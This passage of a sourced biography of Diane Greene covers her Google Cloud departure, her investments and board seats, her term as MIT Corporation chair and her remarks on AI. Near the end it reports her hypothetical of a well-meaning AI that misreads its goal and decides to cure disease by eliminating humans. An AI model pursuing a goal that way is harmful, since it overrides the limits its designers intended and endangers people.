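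An undated, AI-generated profile of Greene on CEOInterviews.AI gives a different account, beside the video *The House Fund Presents x Diane Greene* (2025). It quotes her as saying that Google signed up to provide AI for mine detection and disaster response, and that defence officials told her the headlines showed signs of foreign interference. The quotations may come from her April 2025 talk to MIT alumni, *MITCNC Spotlight 2025 Keynote by Diane Greene, Founder/CEO of VMWare* (2025), but the profile does not identify the recording, so they are unconfirmed. The claim about mine detection and disaster response conflicts with the 2018 reports on what the software did. Even if foreign interference affected the coverage, it would not explain the petition or the internal emails.

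In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In its revised principles, the company promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rules out any particular use.

### Departure

Greene announced on November 16, 2018, that she would leave in January. She wrote that she had planned to stay for two years and had stayed for three. She said she now wanted to turn to mentoring and education, including investing in companies run by women with a background in engineering or science. Her replacement would be Thomas Kurian, who had left the software company Oracle in September, reportedly after disagreeing with its chairman, Larry Ellison, over cloud products. Pichai thanked her and said he was "super happy" that she would stay on Alphabet's board.

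Unnamed sources described a less comfortable relationship between Greene and Pichai. According to ITPro, Pichai sympathised with the Maven protesters, while Greene resisted calls to end the work because she thought it could lead to more government business. The two also reportedly disagreed about acquisitions, and Google's leaders may have been unhappy with how little market share the company had gained from its spending.

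Greene's explanation for leaving is plausible, since three years is a reasonable stay for someone who had to be talked into the job. The reported disagreements may still have happened, and her regrets about her dealings with the rest of Google make at least some of them easy to believe. Nothing on the record shows that Google forced her out, as VMware had.

Greene remained on Alphabet's board until her term ended at the annual meeting in June 2019. She did not stand for re-election.

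## Investments, company boards, MIT and statements on AI

### Seed investments and advice to founders

Between VMware and Google, Greene invested seed money in several start-ups and advised their founders. She named three of them in her 2017 Y Combinator talk to women founders. Cloudera sold software for storing and analysing very large data sets. Pure Storage built flash storage equipment and competed with EMC, which was VMware's parent company when Greene lost her job at VMware. Unity Technologies made tools for video game developers. Cloudera and Pure Storage had already gone public when she spoke, and Unity followed in 2020. Greene gave no amounts and named only companies that had done well, so the list does not show how well she invested overall.

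She also told the founders that she no longer had time to fund or advise start-ups. She evidently resumed doing so after leaving Google, because A.P. Moller Holding (2020), a Danish investment company whose board she was about to join, described her that March as investing in and advising technology start-ups.

Much of her advice came from her own companies, including their setbacks. At Bebop, her original co-founder left, she felt out of her element at first, and the early designs had the wrong look and feel. The team kept going and, she said, became a "powerhouse" for design and for tools to build business software. She concluded that tenacity pays off, though Bebop is an awkward example because it had no product on sale when Google bought it. Tenacity was also her main advice to entrepreneurs at the Computer History Museum that July, according to Hackford. She told them to remember where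 they wanted to go and why, to recruit good people with a compelling vision, and then to let them work.

She has reportedly described choosing to be unusually generous with stock at VMware. The AI-generated profile beside *The House Fund Presents x Diane Greene* quotes her as saying that venture capitalists called her a socialist for it, but that it helped create a culture people wanted to belong to. The profile also quotes a story about the dot-com crash of April 2000, in which venture capitalists wanted to lower VMware's valuation, and she refused and closed the investment from Dell the next day. The stories fit her other accounts of keeping investors at a distance, but the wording is unconfirmed.

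### Company boards

In 2006, while running VMware, Greene joined the board of Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software. She stayed for more than 11 years. According to an Intuit filing (2017), she decided to leave on October 19, 2017, and would serve until the annual meeting in January 2018. Some biographies give 2017, the year of her decision, as the end of her service. In Intuit's announcement, chief executive Brad Smith recalled that the company had been about to move to the cloud when she arrived, and thanked her for helping it change.

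She was also a director of SAP, the German business software company, by January 2019, according to FinTech Futures' *Tiger makes Stripe roar with $100m funding*. She sat on the supervisory board, which in a German company is separate from the executives and oversees them. SAP's shareholders elected her when they voted on all of their representatives, E3 Magazine reported. She resigned in December 2020, according to SAP (2021), two months after she became chair at MIT.

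The online payments company Stripe added Greene to its board in January 2019, the month she left Google Cloud. Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, announced the appointment on Twitter and repeated the investor Ben Horowitz's description of her as a "god level CEO", Pulse 2.0 reported. Horowitz was not a neutral judge, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in both Bebop and Stripe. Stripe still listed Greene as a director on a company page that gave its payment total for 2022, so she served until at least 2023. Stripe had removed her name by the time it updated the page with its 2024 total.

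Wix (2020), an Israeli company that makes website-building software, announced on February 20, 2020, that Greene had joined its board. It proposed her for re-election in its *Notice of Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2022). She has since left, probably after October 21, 2024, when Wix reported nine directors, two of them women. Wix's *Board of Directors* now lists eight people, only one of them a woman.

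Greene was a director of A.P. Moller Holding, the parent of the shipping company A.P. Moller - Maersk. Biographies often say mistakenly that she sits on the board of Maersk itself. The holding company expected shareholders to elect her on April 20, 2020, and its annual report for that year lists her as a director. Its chairman, Ane Mærsk Mc-Kinney Uggla, welcomed her experience in technology and her "personal passion for the sea".

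Of these five directorships, only the one at A.P. Moller Holding could still be current in December 2026, and that is unconfirmed. An undated Computer History Museum biography lists both the Maersk and Stripe seats, but it is out of date about Stripe, so it is weak evidence that she still holds the Maersk seat.

Greene has also served on the boards of non-profits including Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons; the California Academy of Sciences; and the Peninsula Open Space Trust, a land conservation group. She has co-chaired the advisory board of Berkeley's engineering school.

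### The MIT Corporation

The MIT Corporation elects the university's president and its own members. It had 78 members when Greene became chair. Most serve a fixed term, usually five years. Others serve for life, and a few are members because of another office they hold, such as president of the alumni association.

The president runs MIT and answers to its board, the Corporation, which the chair leads. The chair presides over every meeting of the Corporation and chairs its executive committee. The chair also sits on the committees for fundraising and for governance and nominations, and on the board of the company that invests MIT's endowment.

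Greene's first term on the MIT Corporation began on July 1, 2008, a week before VMware announced her dismissal. *Newly Elected Members of the MIT Corporation* (2008), published in the student newspaper The Tech on July 9, still listed her as president and chief executive of VMware. She served on the Corporation's executive committee from 2011 to 2013, became a life member in 2013, and served on the membership committee from 2016 to 2020. MIT also lists five visiting committees she joined, which are groups of outsiders who review a department's work and advise on it. She chaired the committee for mechanical engineering and served on those for biological engineering, materials science, electrical engineering and computer science, and brain science.

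The MIT Corporation elected her chair in August 2020, and she took over from Robert Millard on October 2. She was the first woman in the post, and MIT changed the title from "Chairman" to "Chair". Rafael Reif, then MIT's president, said the next few years would bring public health risks, economic volatility, climate change, questions about the future of residential education, and a reckoning over racial justice. He said her career in technology and long service to MIT made her an outstanding choice.

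The pandemic was the most immediate of these problems. Many students and staff were about to start the academic year remotely. In an interview for The Tech's *Diane B. Greene SM ’78 elected as incoming Chair* (2020), Greene called the separation a huge loss for students and said the Corporation would support the people moving MIT's teaching online. She had looked on MIT's computing website for tools to help students work together, and she planned to call every member of the Corporation for ideas.

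She told the newspaper that every trustee she spoke to raised climate change, and that the Corporation had to make sure MIT could work on it in every way it needed to. MIT's 2015 climate plan ruled out selling its investments in fossil fuel companies. Greene's comments were about research, not those investments. She said that people who design a new material or algorithm should consider its sustainability and its effect on human dignity as they work.

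The Corporation's most important decision while Greene was chair was choosing a new president. Reif announced in February 2022 that he would step down after ten years. On October 20, the Corporation elected Sally Kornbluth, a biologist who had been Duke University's provost, or chief academic officer, since 2014. She took office on January 1, 2023, as the second woman to lead MIT. According to The Tech (2022), women would then hold all three of the university's top posts (president, provost and chancellor) for the first time.

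Greene introduced Kornbluth at the press conference. She said that Kornbluth's record at Duke had made her the clear frontrunner among four finalists, iNFOnews reported. A search committee had met the candidates, and the full Corporation, the board Greene chaired, made the decision.

In 2022 the MIT Corporation elected nine term members and three life members, MIT News reported, including Noubar Afeyan, a co-founder of the vaccine maker Moderna, and Danielle Geathers, who had graduated that year. According to MIT, the Corporation elected eight more term members and two more life members in 2023, including Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who founded the Indian biotechnology company Biocon.

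The investor Mark Gorenberg succeeded Greene as chair on July 1, 2023. She had held the post for two years and nine months, less than half as long as Millard, and remained a life member. In MIT News' *Mark Gorenberg ’76 elected chair of the MIT Corporation*, Gorenberg called her "instrumental" in helping the administration address its needs in computing, cybersecurity and digital transformation. Praise from a successor is expected, and he named no particular project, but the work matches her experience. Gorenberg was still chair in May 2026, when the Corporation re-elected him, according to MIT News' *MIT Corporation elects 10 term members, two life members for 2026* (2026).

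Another former colleague on the Corporation, introducing Greene at an MIT Club of Northern California event on April 24, 2025, called her an essential advocate for free speech at MIT at a time when it was "being tested". The machine-made transcript of *MITCNC Spotlight 2025 Keynote by Diane Greene, Founder/CEO of VMWare* gives his name as John Chisum. He may have had in mind the dispute that began in 2021, when an MIT department cancelled a public lecture by the geophysicist Dorian Abbot, who had criticised university diversity programmes. The faculty adopted a statement supporting free expression in December 2022. Both events fell within Greene's term as chair, but he did not mention either event or say what she did. His praise is good evidence that a fellow trustee valued her support, but it does not indicate that she was responsible for the faculty's statement.

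### Statements on AI

Greene's best-documented comments on AI date from July 2017, when she was selling it at Google. She told an audience at the Computer History Museum that she was excited about the "AI revolution". Her division was building AI into its services for customers, and Google was using it to make its own buildings greener. While explaining why she wanted diverse teams, she also warned that careless developers can build their unconscious bias into AI. For example, a program trained on a company's past hiring decisions can repeat the prejudices of the people who made them. A more diverse team may be more likely to notice such bias, but it still has to test for it.

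In her 2020 interview with The Tech, she said that many technologies have long-term as well as short-term consequences and that their developers should consider the whole range of possibilities. She was speaking of technology in general, but her request that people think about human dignity when they produce a new algorithm clearly covers AI.

Her reported comments from April 2025 are darker. The AI-generated profile, probably drawing on her talk to MIT alumni, quotes her as saying that AI is changing civilization in ways "yet undetermined" and that all big technology shifts bring both good and bad.

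According to the profile, she then cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, that there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction. She illustrated the danger with a well-intentioned system that misunderstands its goal and concludes that it could cure disease by eliminating humans. Such a system would do harm by pursuing its goal literally, without the limits that its designers took for granted. The quotations do not show whether Greene agrees with Hinton's estimate or has one of her own, but by citing it to an audience of engineers, she at least suggested that they should take the risk seriously.

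She was more direct about jobs. The profile quotes her as saying that AI can easily automate traditional entry-level work in law, software, medicine, architecture and banking. As an example, she reportedly said that Spotify had just told its managers to prove that AI couldn't do a job before hiring anyone for it. The company was almost certainly Shopify, which makes software for online shops and whose chief executive had published a similar instruction earlier that month. Either Greene misspoke or the software transcribed her incorrectly, and the mistake is a good reason not to rely on the profile's exact wording.

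Greene does not propose a law, a regulation or a pause in AI development in any of the profile's quotations. The profile quotes only a few sentences from a 54-minute event, so she may have discussed policy in the rest of her talk.
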